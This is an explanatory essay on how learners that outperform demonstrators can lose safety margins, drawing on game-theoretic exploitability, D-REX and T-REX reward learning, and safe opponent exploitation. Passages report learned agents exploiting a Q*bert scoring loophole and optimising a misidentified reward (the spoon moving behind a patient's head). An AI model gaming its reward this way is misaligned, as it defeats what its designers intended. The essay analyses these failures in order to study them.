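# Surpassing human demonstrators without giving up their safety margins

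## What is a safety margin, and how can a better learner lose one?

A safety margin is the amount of worst-case loss that a way of acting avoids, often by doing somewhat worse in ordinary conditions. A driver who keeps a long gap to the car ahead arrives a little later on most days but avoids a collision when that car brakes hard. A poker player who sometimes calls a bet with a mediocre hand loses a little to opponents who rarely bluff but prevents a habitual bluffer from taking every pot.

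Many programs build on human behaviour. Some copy recorded play and then improve on it, while others predict how a person will act and choose the most profitable reply. The person or policy the program starts from is the demonstrator, and the system that tries to do better is the learner. A learner can beat its demonstrator on average and still have a far worse worst case, because a safety margin protects against conditions that mostly did not occur and so had little effect on the average. This is easier to see in game theory, where the worst case in a two-player game is defined exactly as the opponent who does the most damage.

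### The basic terms

A payoff is the number a player receives at the end of a game. A strategy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation the player can recognise. (Researchers usually say "policy" when the player faces an environment, such as a road or a video game.) Write σ for the player's strategy, τ for the opponent's, and r(a, b) for the player's payoff when the player chooses action a and the opponent chooses b. The expected payoff is then an average over all pairs of actions, each weighted by its probability:

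u(σ, τ) = Σₐ Σ_b σ(a) · τ(b) · r(a, b)

*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) uses this form for games in which both sides move once, at the same time. In longer games, the sum runs over all the ways play can unfold.

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss, so that the opponent's payoff is −u(σ, τ). In a two-player zero-sum game, each side can guarantee itself a certain average payoff whatever the other side does. The highest such guarantee is the game value:

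v = max_σ min_τ u(σ, τ)

The inner part finds the opponent who hurts each strategy most. The outer part picks the strategy that does best against its worst opponent. A strategy σ\* that guarantees the game value, so that min_τ u(σ\*, τ) = v, is called a Nash equilibrium strategy. The name comes from the more general Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are each a best reply to the other. In two-player zero-sum games, the two definitions are equivalent.

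Equilibrium play is safe but often wins less than it could. In rock-paper-scissors, it means choosing each move with probability one third, which earns zero on average against all opponents, even weak ones. McCracken and Bowling report that such a player came 20th out of 25 in the first international programming competition for the game. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) make the general criticism that an equilibrium player secures the game value but gives up anything more it could win from a flawed opponent.

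To collect that extra, a player needs an opponent model, an estimate τ̂ of how the opponent plays, usually built from observed play. The best response is the strategy that earns most against one given opponent strategy, here the model:

BR(τ̂) = argmax_σ u(σ, τ̂)

Two quantities then describe how a strategy fares. Exploitation is how much it earns above the game value against a particular opponent:

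exploitation(σ, τ) = u(σ, τ) − v

Exploitability is how far it falls below the game value against the opponent that is worst for it:

ex(σ) = max_τ [v − u(σ, τ)]

The second formula follows *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, by Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) and Li and Huang both express the same quantity as the most an opponent can win beyond its own game value. An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability, but a best response may have a very large one, which is why Johanson and colleagues call best responses "very brittle". They earn the most if the model of the opponent is right, and often do badly if it is wrong.

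A learner that tracks its winnings measures how well it exploits the opponents it has faced, but learns almost nothing about its exploitability, which is how much it could lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. Exploitability depends only on the learner's own strategy, so a strategy can be highly exploitable even if no one has ever played the opponent that would reveal this.

### Ten times the winnings, ten times the risk

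Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors. The loser of each game pays the winner one point, and nobody pays after a tie. One player has watched the other long enough to know that they play rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. A lean towards rock is realistic enough, since the online essay *rock paper scissors is not solved in practice* reports that 35% of people open with it.

The demonstrator plays rock 30%, paper 40% and scissors 30%, slightly favouring the move that beats rock. The learner studies the same opponent, computes the best response, and always plays paper. The table gives average payoffs per game.

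| Player's strategy | Against all rock | Against all paper | Against all scissors | Against the observed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always paper (the learner) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Always scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 30/40/30 (the demonstrator) | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.025 |
| One third each (equilibrium) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner's 0.25 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1). The demonstrator's average weights the three pure moves by how often the demonstrator uses them, which gives 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.3 × (−0.25) = 0.025, a tenth of what the learner earns.

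Each strategy's worst case is the lowest payoff in its row against a pure opponent. An opponent who mixes moves can't do more damage, because the result is a weighted average of the three columns. For both strategies, the worst column is scissors. The demonstrator gets 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.10, and the learner gets −1. Since the game value is 0, their exploitabilities are 0.10 and 1.00. Moving to paper gains the learner 0.225 per game against this opponent but lowers its worst-case payoff by 0.90 per game.

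The demonstrator's strategy is the same as playing the equilibrium mix 90% of the time and paper the other 10%. The equilibrium mix breaks even on average, so all of the demonstrator's profit and risk come from that 10%. The learner plays only paper, which is why its profit and risk are both ten times as large.

The danger need not be a rare event either. The essay on rock-paper-scissors describes how its writer saw a chart of how people play, challenged a friend, and lost by playing paper against scissors, because the friend had seen the same chart and guessed what its readers would do. A player who loses this way can stop playing paper, and Caen and colleagues describe human experts as making such adjustments while they build up a picture of the opponent. But an opponent can exploit adjustment too. McCracken and Bowling discuss fictitious play, an old method that counts the opponent's past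 moves and always plays the best response to the counts. An opponent who knows the rule can compute the next move in advance and beat it.

Better exploitation does not always make a player more exploitable, although the two strategies above suggest that it does. In this game, another mix earns 0.05 against the observed opponent, twice what the demonstrator earns, with exploitability still at 0.10. But only a player who always chooses paper can earn the full 0.25, and that raises exploitability to 1.00.

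### Three meanings of "worst case"

Researchers use "worst case" to mean at least three different things, and a strategy can look reckless under one meaning and prudent under the other two.

Exploitability measures how well a strategy does against the **worst-case opponent**. The search for that opponent covers every possible strategy, regardless of how opponents have played before.

**The worst environment consistent with the data** is a narrower idea. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe learners that estimate how their environment works from noisy or scarce observations. Such a learner can allow for its own errors by keeping a whole set P of possible models and choosing the policy π with the best expected return R (the total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less) under the least favourable of them:

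max_π min_{p ∈ P} E_{π,p}(R)

In the example, the learner always plays paper, so its average payoff is the opponent's share of rock minus its share of scissors. If the data rule out any opponent whose frequencies differ from the observed ones by more than ten percentage points, the least favourable opponent still allowed plays rock 40%, paper 25% and scissors 35%. Against this opponent, the learner earns 0.05 per game and the demonstrator earns a tenth of that, 0.005. By this standard the learner has the better worst case, even though an opponent that always plays scissors would take 1.00 per game from it.

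*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* connects the two ideas. Its method models the opponent as a set of strategies that very probably contains the true one, and so keeps the expected payoff above the guaranteed level with high probability. This protection is weaker if the opponent stops playing a strategy in the set, which may happen when the opponent reacts to being exploited.

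**The worst episode observed** is the lowest score in a batch of trials. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) uses it to compare a demonstrator, which is a partly trained program, with D-REX, a method that infers a reward from demonstrations and then optimises it. The learner's lowest score beat the demonstrator's in six of seven Atari games, including Breakout (62 against 17) and Enduro (152 against 37), but was worse in Pong (−21 against −5). The paper concludes that the method learned safer policies in those six games. That seems too strong, because in Q\*bert the learner was using a known loophole that yields almost unlimited points. Its lowest score there, 7,675 against the demonstrator's 575, shows mainly that the loophole worked every time.

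Rock-paper-scissors shows how misleading this measure can be. If both strategies play twenty matches of 100 games against the observed opponent, the learner's worst match will typically end about 10 points ahead and the demonstrator's about 13 points behind. But the learner loses 100 points in a single match against an opponent who always plays scissors.

Even when there is no adversary and outcomes vary only by chance, the lowest score observed can be far above the lowest possible score. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Matthias Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and another 310, leaving out a small term common to both. The worst possible outcome is 44 under the first policy and 310 under the second. A batch of trials that happened to miss the bad outcome would rank the riskier policy higher.

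One reasonable objection to this concern is that worst-case criteria are too restrictive, because they count severe events so rare that they may never occur. García and Fernández relay this view and cite an experiment by Chris Gaskett in which a learner following such a criterion became so pessimistic that its caution did more harm than good. The objection is strongest where nothing in the environment is trying to exploit the learner, and much weaker in a game, where an opponent who finds the weakness can cause the rare event on purpose and repeat it in the next round.

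### Caution that looks like waste, and caution that is waste

A safety margin looks wasteful until the danger it guards against appears. In 1,000 games against the observed opponent, the learner collects about 250 points and the demonstrator about 25, but these scores don't include the losses that the demonstrator's mixing would have prevented. Even if an opponent who always plays scissors occasionally appeared at random, the learner would stay ahead on average until that opponent accounted for more than a fifth of the games.

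This also happens outside games. Cassava roots contain compounds that release cyanide, and traditional processing removes them but takes considerable time and labour. Communities that shortened the process because of food shortage, war or poverty have suffered outbreaks of acute poisoning and paralytic disease. A learner that counted only the flour produced per day would recommend shortening the process.

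Not every human habit that hurts performance protects against something. In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, the coach can have the team kick the ball, either away to the opponent or at the goal for three points. The coach can also "go for it" with another ordinary play, which gives the opponent the ball where the play ends if it falls short. In *Do Firms Maximize?*, Romer (2005) estimated the value of each choice from more than 700 professional games. For a fourth down two yards from the opponent's goal line early in the game, he found going for it worthwhile if it succeeds at least 18% of the time. It actually succeeds about 45% of the time, and trying it adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of winning. Teams kicked all nine times they were in that position.

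Romer points out that ordinary risk aversion cannot explain this. One team wins and the other loses, so even a coach who dreads losing should maximise the chance of winning. Romer considers two other explanations. Coaches, owners or fans may dislike seeing the chance of winning drop during a game, but to account for one common decision they would have to weigh drops about three times as heavily as rises. Or coaches may want to win but rely on experience and intuition, and out of mere habit bring to the game a caution that makes sense elsewhere in life.

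Later work weakens this verdict but does not overturn it. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023) note in *Analytics, have some humility* that a data set of 600,825 plays contains only 4,101 games with a winner, which is a small sample for estimating chances of winning. They refitted their model to 101 resampled versions of the data and checked how often the recommendation stayed the same. For fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, they were confident of the best choice in only 48% of cases and uncertain in 27%. So in many situations, an analyst who called a coach too timid was relying on noise, and a learner that copied the analyst would have dropped the coach's caution without good evidence that it was useless. But in the cases where Brill and colleagues were confident, coaches chose correctly 91% of the time when they should have kicked and only 49% of the time when they should have gone for it. A learner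 that makes better choices than the coaches on those plays gives up no protection against losing.

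## How do learners outperform their demonstrators, and where does the caution drop out?

A program trained to copy professional football coaches would go on kicking from the two-yard line. Researchers call training on recorded behaviour imitation learning, and its simplest form is behavioural cloning. The learner treats each recorded situation s and the action a that followed as an example, and looks for the policy π that makes the recorded actions most probable:

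max_π Π π(a | s)

The product runs over all recorded pairs of s and a. The formula doesn't account for how the actions turned out, so a clone learns blunders as readily as good moves. Random blunders are an exception. If a demonstrator chooses correctly 70% of the time and makes random mistakes the rest of the time, a clone that always takes the most common action is right every time. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum expect at most a slight gain from this. Taking the most common action also doesn't correct errors that demonstrators share, such as the coaches' kicking.

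Clones also add their own errors. One wrong action can put a clone in a situation its demonstrator never encountered, where it has no example to follow and is more likely to go wrong again, so the total loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. In six of the nine tasks Brown and colleagues tried, the clone scored lower on average than its demonstrator.

This ceiling applies to copies of one person or of people with similar habits. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system trained on almost all human writing and given fast search and other tools could outperform any single person.

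A learner that copies a demonstrator picks up some of the demonstrator's caution. *MobileH2R* (2025) describes a robot that learns to take objects from people's hands by copying computer-generated demonstrations. When the demonstrations no longer steered around future obstacles, the trained robot touched the person in 16.1% of trials, up from 10.9%. Dropping the limits on the robot's final pose raised the figure to 19.8%.

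But a copy can match its demonstrator in ordinary conditions and still lose part of the safety margin. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026), a scripted controller showed a simulated robot how to slot a parcel into a holder, at speeds from half to twice normal. At normal speed, the controller and the best of three copies both succeeded in all 100 trials. At double speed, the controller succeeded in 84 and the copy in 53. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 50 to 297 raised the copy's success rate from 27% to 100% at normal speed, but only from 46% to 53% at double speed. This is one task in simulation, but it shows that a learner can lose some of the margin before it even tries to outperform its demonstrator.

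### Inferring a goal and optimising it

To outperform the demonstrator, a learner needs a standard by which the demonstrations could have been better. Inverse reinforcement learning infers this standard from behaviour, as a reward for each situation. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much of that reward as possible. For example, a clumsy driver who keeps steering back to the middle of the lane reveals a goal that a steadier controller can achieve better.

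Many inverse methods look for a reward under which the demonstrator is already close to optimal, which leaves little to improve. T-REX, a 2019 method, avoided this by having people rank the demonstrations from worst to best. D-REX, which followed the same year, produces the ranking automatically:

1. Clone the demonstrator. For each Atari game, the researchers used ten demonstrations by a partly trained program.
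2. Run the clone with rising noise. With probability ε, a random action replaces the clone's choice. Five noise levels from 0.02 to 1, with 20 runs at each, give 100 runs. Noisier play is usually worse, so each run ranks above all runs with more noise.
3. Fit a reward to the ranking. A neural network assigns a reward R̂(s) to each situation, and the training adjusts it until less noisy runs have higher totals.
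4. Run reinforcement learning on R̂, here for 50 million frames of play.

The third step minimises a pairwise loss:

L = −(1/|P|) Σ log [ exp R̂(τⱼ) / (exp R̂(τᵢ) + exp R̂(τⱼ)) ]

Here R̂(τ) is the total reward along a run τ, and the sum covers the set P of pairs in which run j ranks above run i. The fraction is the model's probability that j is the better run. If the better run has a total reward of 2 and the worse run has 1, the fraction is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the totals are swapped, the fraction is 0.27 and the pair adds 1.31.

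Training therefore raises the reward for whatever becomes more common as the noise falls. In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, this includes broken bricks, and reinforcement learning can go on to break more than the demonstrator did. The average score rose from 34.5 to 94.7. D-REX beat the best single demonstration in eight of the nine tasks.

Brown and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator's average. Write J\* for the best achievable return and J_D for the demonstrator's:

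J\* − J_D > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

The left side measures how much the demonstrator could improve. The term ε_Φ measures how much the situations visited by the learner's policy differ in their features from those visited by the best policy. The discount factor γ makes each later step count for less, and ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error of the learned reward in any situation. When γ is 0.99, the condition multiplies that error by 200.

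So the guarantee depends on the reward being accurate everywhere, including in disasters that no run has reached, where a large error is most likely. Even when the reward is that accurate, the learner is guaranteed only to do better on average.

### The risk table

The table below gives Brown and colleagues' lowest observed scores for all seven Atari games, with the clone's alongside.

| Game | Demonstrator | Clone | D-REX |
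|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 900 | 528 | 2,916 |
| Breakout | 17 | 13 | 62 |
| Enduro | 37 | 35 | 152 |
| Pong | −5 | −2 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 575 | 650 | 7,675 |
| Seaquest | 320 | 280 | 800 |
| Space Invaders | 190 | 120 | 575 |

The table is decent evidence that D-REX's higher averages did not come with frequent disasters in the six games where its lowest score rose, although the Q\*bert figure reflects a loophole. In Pong, D-REX failed rather than trading safety for performance, since the average fell too, from 3.7 to −9.5.

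In this comparison, D-REX's figures come from 20 runs and the demonstrator's from 10, which if anything counts against D-REX, because a larger batch is more likely to include a bad run. But the researchers trained D-REX three times per game and reported the attempt with the best true score, a choice that requires knowing the true score. In Seaquest, the 20 D-REX runs averaged 801 with a standard deviation of 4.4, so together they provide little more information than a single run.

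The table also leaves out the two simulated robots. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, D-REX doubled the demonstrator's average return from 1,029 to 2,072, but with a standard deviation of 1,574. A spread that wide suggests some runs scored well below the demonstrator's usual return.

A more basic limit is that every run used the game the learner had trained on. Finding the worst case over environments would require testing it in changed versions of the game, such as ones with faster enemies or lagging controls. The demonstrators were also programs, so the learner had no chance to pick up, or lose, whatever caution people bring to a task.

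### A walk along a cliff

Suppose a path runs beside a cliff. Keeping d metres from the edge adds d minutes to the walk. The chance of falling is 10% at the very edge and shrinks tenfold with each metre. If a fall is as bad as losing L minutes, the expected loss is:

loss(d) = d + L × 0.1^(d+1)

| Distance from edge | Chance of a fall | Loss if L = 5,000 | Loss if L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 10% | 500 | 5 |
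| 1 m | 1% | 51 | **1.5** |
| 2 m | 0.1% | 7 | 2.05 |
| 3 m | 0.01% | **3.5** | 3.005 |
| 4 m | 0.001% | 4.05 | 4.0005 |

Suppose the true penalty for a fall is 5,000. Demonstrators who know this walk 3 metres from the edge. A learner that estimates the penalty at 50 calculates that the best path is 1 metre from the edge. This path saves two minutes per walk, but the learner falls a hundred times as often. Its true expected loss is 51, compared with 3.5 for the demonstrators.

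A short trial would probably miss this. The learner has an 82% chance of completing 20 walks without a fall, and in that case each walk takes it one minute, compared with three for the demonstrators. A risk table based on those walks would show the learner ahead on both its average and its worst result.

### How the penalty comes out too low

Even a learner that knew the exact chance of a fall at each distance, and assumed that the demonstrators choose perfectly, couldn't infer the exact penalty L from their path. Walking at 3 metres is the best choice for any L between about 1,100 and 11,100, and the range is wider for a learner that knows less. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that infinitely many rewards can fit one observed policy, including a constant reward, under which all behaviour is equally good.

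Brown and colleagues give a small example of why this matters. An expert picks the best of three actions, and a learner can't tell from that choice whether the other two are slightly or vastly worse. This uncertainty is harmless as long as the best action remains available.

Observing more of the same behaviour doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, under certain assumptions, behaviour in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Watching the same walkers on a windy day would narrow the range for L.

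Rankings also help, but a method can fail to use all the information in them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward that is consistent with stated limits on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best. It constructs data sets that leave almost no doubt about which rewards are right, and proves that a reward fitted to them with a T-REX-style loss can still be wrong by more than a fixed amount.

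The records also contain few failures. There is a 99% chance that a hundred walks at 3 metres include no fall, in which case the data show the drawback of the detour a hundred times but never the harm of falling. Data cleaning can remove the few failures that are recorded. Enwerem and colleagues, for example, trained their copies only on the 297 of 300 demonstrations that succeeded. In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), robots that also learned from recorded collisions crashed less than robots trained on successes alone, provided that the method treated the collisions as things to avoid. Mixing them in with the successes without this distinction gave the worst results.

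D-REX partly gets around this because its noisy clones crash often. In Seaquest, the learned reward included a large penalty for being about to hit an enemy. But Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, object that random noise does damage only if it comes at a critical moment, and that the resulting failures cover only some of what can go wrong. Their method degrades the behaviour systematically instead. An earlier method related to D-REX, described in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020), fits a smooth curve to the fall in performance as noise rises. This uses more information than the ranking of the runs, but still relies on noise to produce failures. All of these methods need a setting where crashes do little harm. Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Safety-Aware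 Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, instead disturb the expert during the demonstrations so that the data include recoveries from danger.

A learner that doesn't know a precaution's purpose also sees it as a mistake. The walkers' detour adds three minutes to every trip. If the learner considers arriving early as a possible goal but not staying alive, it can only conclude that the walkers are bad at choosing paths. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models of choice before the inferred reward becomes faulty.

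D-REX gives a clear example of how caution can drop out. In early trials, the learner sometimes sat at a game's start screen and collected small rewards for staying alive. The researchers responded by adding runs in which the player does nothing and ranking them below all others. That is sensible for Atari, but they concede that doing nothing may be the best policy in extremely risky settings, which they leave to future work.

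Slowness is a harder case because it can be caution or clumsiness. *SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen et al., 2025) treats the slow pace of human demonstrations as a limit on output, and runs cloned robot policies up to 4 times faster in simulation and 3.2 times faster on real robots. Much of that slowness probably comes from the awkwardness of steering a robot remotely. The system slows down for delicate steps, which it recognises from complicated motion or the gripper opening and closing. But a demonstrator who slowed down because someone's hand was nearby might show neither sign. The main performance measure also penalises all failures equally, so a dropped block counts the same as a more dangerous error.

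### Optimising past the data

A reward that is accurate on the recorded behaviour can still fail once a learner optimises it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) generated runs by adding noise to a good policy, much as D-REX does, but ranked them by the true reward, so the ranking was correct. In a task that involved feeding a patient with a spoon, the learned reward scored the better of two unseen runs higher 97.6% of the time. Yet the policy trained on it succeeded in only 60% of trials, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward.

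The learned reward was wrong because the spoon approached the mouth from the front in almost all the recorded runs. This let the network reward a lower signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. Both fall until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the patient's head. The learned reward gave the policy that did this a score of 277 and the good policy 124, while their true scores were −27 and 129. Higher accuracy on the recorded runs would not have exposed the problem, because the spoon hardly ever moved past the mouth in those runs.

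Optimisation can also use up a safety margin while the true score rises. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of T-REX on balancing a pole on a moving cart. T-REX scored 199 on average, compared with 116 for the demonstrations, but slid the cart around far more than the demonstrators had. The researchers also counted how often a run matched or beat a demonstration on every cost at once, including the cart's position and speed. T-REX's runs did so only 0.04 times as often as other demonstrations did, and in four other tasks this ratio rounded to zero. The extra sliding isn't dangerous in itself, but it leaves the cart less track to recover on after a shove.

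An alternative method trains the learner to match or beat the demonstrations on each cost separately. In a moon-landing game, one version of this method scored 193 on average, compared with 173 for the human players who provided the demonstrations and −569 for T-REX.

### What newer methods check

In the seven years since D-REX, work on surpassing demonstrators has gone in several directions, and only some of it has safety as a stated aim. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) adds a bonus for exploring situations the learner is uncertain about, and reports higher average return with less experience. It acknowledges that the method assumes a task in which seeking novelty helps. On the cliff path, the bonus could draw the learner toward the edge, because the strip along it is unexplored.

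*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a learner on demonstrators of unknown and mixed skill by estimating how likely each action is to be optimal. It repeatedly refits these estimates on the learner's own runs, which addresses the kind of drift that Tien and colleagues found. But the model sorts actions only into optimal and suboptimal, with no separate category for slower, safer ones, so whether a precaution survives depends on whether the model rates it as optimal.

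Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, make safety part of the problem by collecting two sets of demonstrations, one from people who follow the safety rules and one from people who get good results. The learner's behaviour d should be as close as possible to the high performers' behaviour d_P, but may include only situations and actions that occur in the safe behaviour d_S:

min D(d ‖ d_P) subject to supp(d) ⊆ supp(d_S)

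Here D measures the difference between two patterns of behaviour, and supp is everything with a nonzero probability in a pattern. Unlike a penalty for departing from the safe demonstrators, this rule doesn't pull the learner towards their slower habits. Seo and colleagues prove that the ideal solution stays out of unsafe regions with high probability. The working program has to estimate the safe region from limited data, so it can still get the boundary wrong.

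The rule also doesn't limit how often the learner goes somewhere the demonstrators went. If careful walkers pass 2 metres from the cliff one day in a hundred, the rule lets the learner do so every day, with ten times the risk of the usual path. The rule would give no protection in rock-paper-scissors, because if the demonstrator mixes all three moves, it would allow the learner to play paper every time.

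## When can a player exploit an opponent without risking anything?

Limiting how much a learner can lose is more direct than restricting its moves. McCracken and Bowling call a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε, and they write SAFE(ε) for the set of all such strategies. SAFE(0) contains only equilibrium strategies, while in rock-paper-scissors SAFE(1) contains every strategy, including always playing paper.

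A fixed ε limits the player's gains when the model of the opponent is right, and can make the player lose ε in every game when the model is wrong. McCracken and Bowling instead change ε as results come in.

### An allowance that grows with success

In the Safe Policy Selection algorithm, ε is the amount the player is allowed to risk. In game t, the player uses strategy σₜ and the opponent makes move bₜ.

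1. Start with ε₁ = f(1), where f is a positive function that shrinks over time.
2. In game t, play whichever strategy in SAFE(εₜ) does best against the opponent model.
3. Observe the opponent's move and update the model.
4. Set the next allowance: εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + f(t+1) + u(σₜ, bₜ) − v.

The allowance rises when the player does better than the game value and falls when the player does worse. The small top-up f(t+1) lets a player who has used up the allowance try again. McCracken and Bowling set f(t) = β/t, where β is the gap between the game value and the lowest payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, β is 1.

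Suppose the model recommends paper. The first allowance is 1, so the player plays paper. If the opponent plays scissors, the next allowance is 1 + 1/2 − 1 = 1/2. The player can now play paper at most 75% of the time and has to play rock, which beats scissors, the other 25%. A second scissors loses the player half a point on average and reduces the allowance to 1/3. If the opponent had opened with rock instead, the second allowance would have been 2.5, and any allowance of 1 or more lets the player follow the model completely.

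To see why the total loss stays small, add up step 4 over T games. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

Σₜ [v − u(σₜ, bₜ)] = f(1) + … + f(T+1) − ε_{T+1} ≤ f(1) + … + f(T)

The left side is the total expected loss relative to the game value. The inequality holds because game T can use up at most ε_T, so at least f(T+1) remains. An opponent gains nothing by losing on purpose to raise the allowance, since the extra allowance is no more than what the opponent has already given away.

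With f(t) = β/t, the right side is β(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), which grows like the logarithm of T. In rock-paper-scissors it is 7.5 points after 1,000 games and 14.4 after a million, so the average loss per game shrinks towards zero.

### Twenty-four programs with insurance

McCracken and Bowling tested Safe Policy Selection on the 24 opponent modellers that had entered the rock-paper-scissors competition alongside the random equilibrium player. In each tournament, every program played 1,000 games against every other. They added the method to one modeller at a time, left its opponents unchanged, and averaged the scores over 50 tournaments. Fifteen of the 24 modellers scored significantly higher with the method. Four scored lower, but none significantly.

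They repeated the experiment with Hedge, an older algorithm that shifts probability towards whichever option has earned more. Here the options were the modeller's recommended move and a random move. The table shows the total scores of four of the programs.

| Program | Original rank | Alone | With Safe Policy Selection | With Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder | 1 | 4,123 | 4,116 | 3,932 |
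| ACT-R Lag2 | 7 | 1,790 | 1,784 | 1,373 |
| RussRocker4 | 11 | 1,583 | 2,731 | 2,424 |
| Peterbot | 25 | −19,674 | 101 | −1,309 |

The weak programs gained most. Peterbot alone lost about 0.8 points per game, which is close to losing every time. RussRocker4 shows what happened in the middle of the field. It had been losing to Iocaine Powder by 519 points per match, and with the method it lost by 14, while its 992-point win over Peterbot stayed the same. (A loss of 14 is possible despite the limit of 7.5 because the limit applies to expected payoffs, and actual results also depend on luck.)

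McCracken and Bowling compare Safe Policy Selection to insurance, since it limits losses but usually gave up a few points per match. In one of two exceptions, Knucklehead's winning margin over Peterbot fell from 803 points to 279 with the method. The researchers suggest that small changes in one program's play can trigger a different style of play in another. The proof guarantees a limit on losses, but not that a good modeller keeps its winnings.

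Hedge guarantees that the player will do about as well as the modeller in the long run, yet five of the stronger programs did significantly worse with it. One reason may be that Hedge can only mix the options it starts with. For example, in rock-paper-scissors, a player who plays paper half the time and a random move otherwise has an exploitability of 0.5 and earns 0.125 per game against an opponent who plays 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. A mix of 75% paper and 25% rock has the same exploitability but earns 0.1875.

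Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, object that McCracken and Bowling prove safety only for endless play, while real matches end. The objection is a little harsh, because McCracken and Bowling's limit on the total loss holds after any number of games. But the limit is above zero, so a player using their method may still expect to lose something.

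### Gifts

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011) conjectured in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* that a player could not exploit an opponent and expect to lose nothing, as Jeary and Turrini recount. Ganzfried and Sandholm disproved the conjecture in *Safe opponent exploitation* (2012) and published a journal version in 2015.

For ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the conjecture is correct. If a player departs from the equilibrium mix, the opponent might happen to play the move that does best against the departure, then switch to the equilibrium mix for the rest of the match. The player would then have lost something in expectation, with no way to win it back. So a player who wants to risk nothing can never depart from the equilibrium, however obvious the opponent's habits are.

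In other games, gifts make safe exploitation possible. An opponent gives a gift by playing a strategy that is not a best response to one of the player's equilibrium strategies. If the player is using that equilibrium strategy at the time, they earn more than the game value without taking any risk, and can later lose the surplus without falling below the game value overall.

In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can't give a player any gifts, because every strategy is a best response to the equilibrium mix. An opponent who plays rock half the time is making a mistake, but loses nothing on average unless the other player takes a risk to exploit it.

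Ganzfried and Sandholm's counterexample adds a bad action to the game. Suppose the opponent has a fourth move that loses one point to rock, paper and scissors alike. The game value is still zero, since a sensible opponent never uses the move. But if the opponent does use it, the equilibrium player is certain to gain a point. The player can then play paper in the next game, and if the opponent answers with scissors, the player's total only falls back to zero.

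### Why a lucky win is not a gift

Risking whatever one has won so far isn't a safe rule. In two games of rock-paper-scissors, a player who uses the equilibrium mix in the first game wins, ties or loses with equal probability. After a win, the player is one point ahead and plays paper, and an opponent who knows the rule plays scissors and wins the point back. After a tie or a loss, the player has nothing to risk and uses the equilibrium mix again, which on average doesn't recover a loss.

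| First game | Result of first game | Expected result of second game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The average total is −1/3 because the player gambles away the lucky wins needed to offset unlucky losses. The rule feels safe because the player never ends up behind after a lucky start.

The safe rule is to risk only what one has won in expectation. Ganzfried and Sandholm's simplest algorithm takes its name from this: Risk What You've Won in Expectation, or RWYWE. It keeps a running total k, which starts at zero, and picks the best strategy against the model from SAFE(kₜ). After each game, the player updates the total:

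kₜ₊₁ = kₜ + u(σₜ, bₜ) − v

The term u(σₜ, bₜ) is the average payoff of the player's mixed strategy against the opponent's move, so luck in the player's own choice of move does not affect it. In the two-game example, the first game adds zero to k whatever happens, and the player keeps playing the equilibrium.

This is Safe Policy Selection without the top-ups. By the same sum as before, the expected total relative to the game value equals the final k. Since each strategy can lose no more than the current k, the total never drops below zero.

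A single gift can let the player exploit an opponent for as long as they play. Suppose the opponent plays the losing fourth move once and otherwise plays 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, and that the player's model of these habits is accurate. The gift raises k to 1, so the player switches to paper. After that, k goes up by one in half the games, goes down by one in a quarter, and otherwise stays the same. The chance that it ever falls back to zero is 0.25/0.5, or one half. If that happens, the player returns to the equilibrium and waits for another gift.

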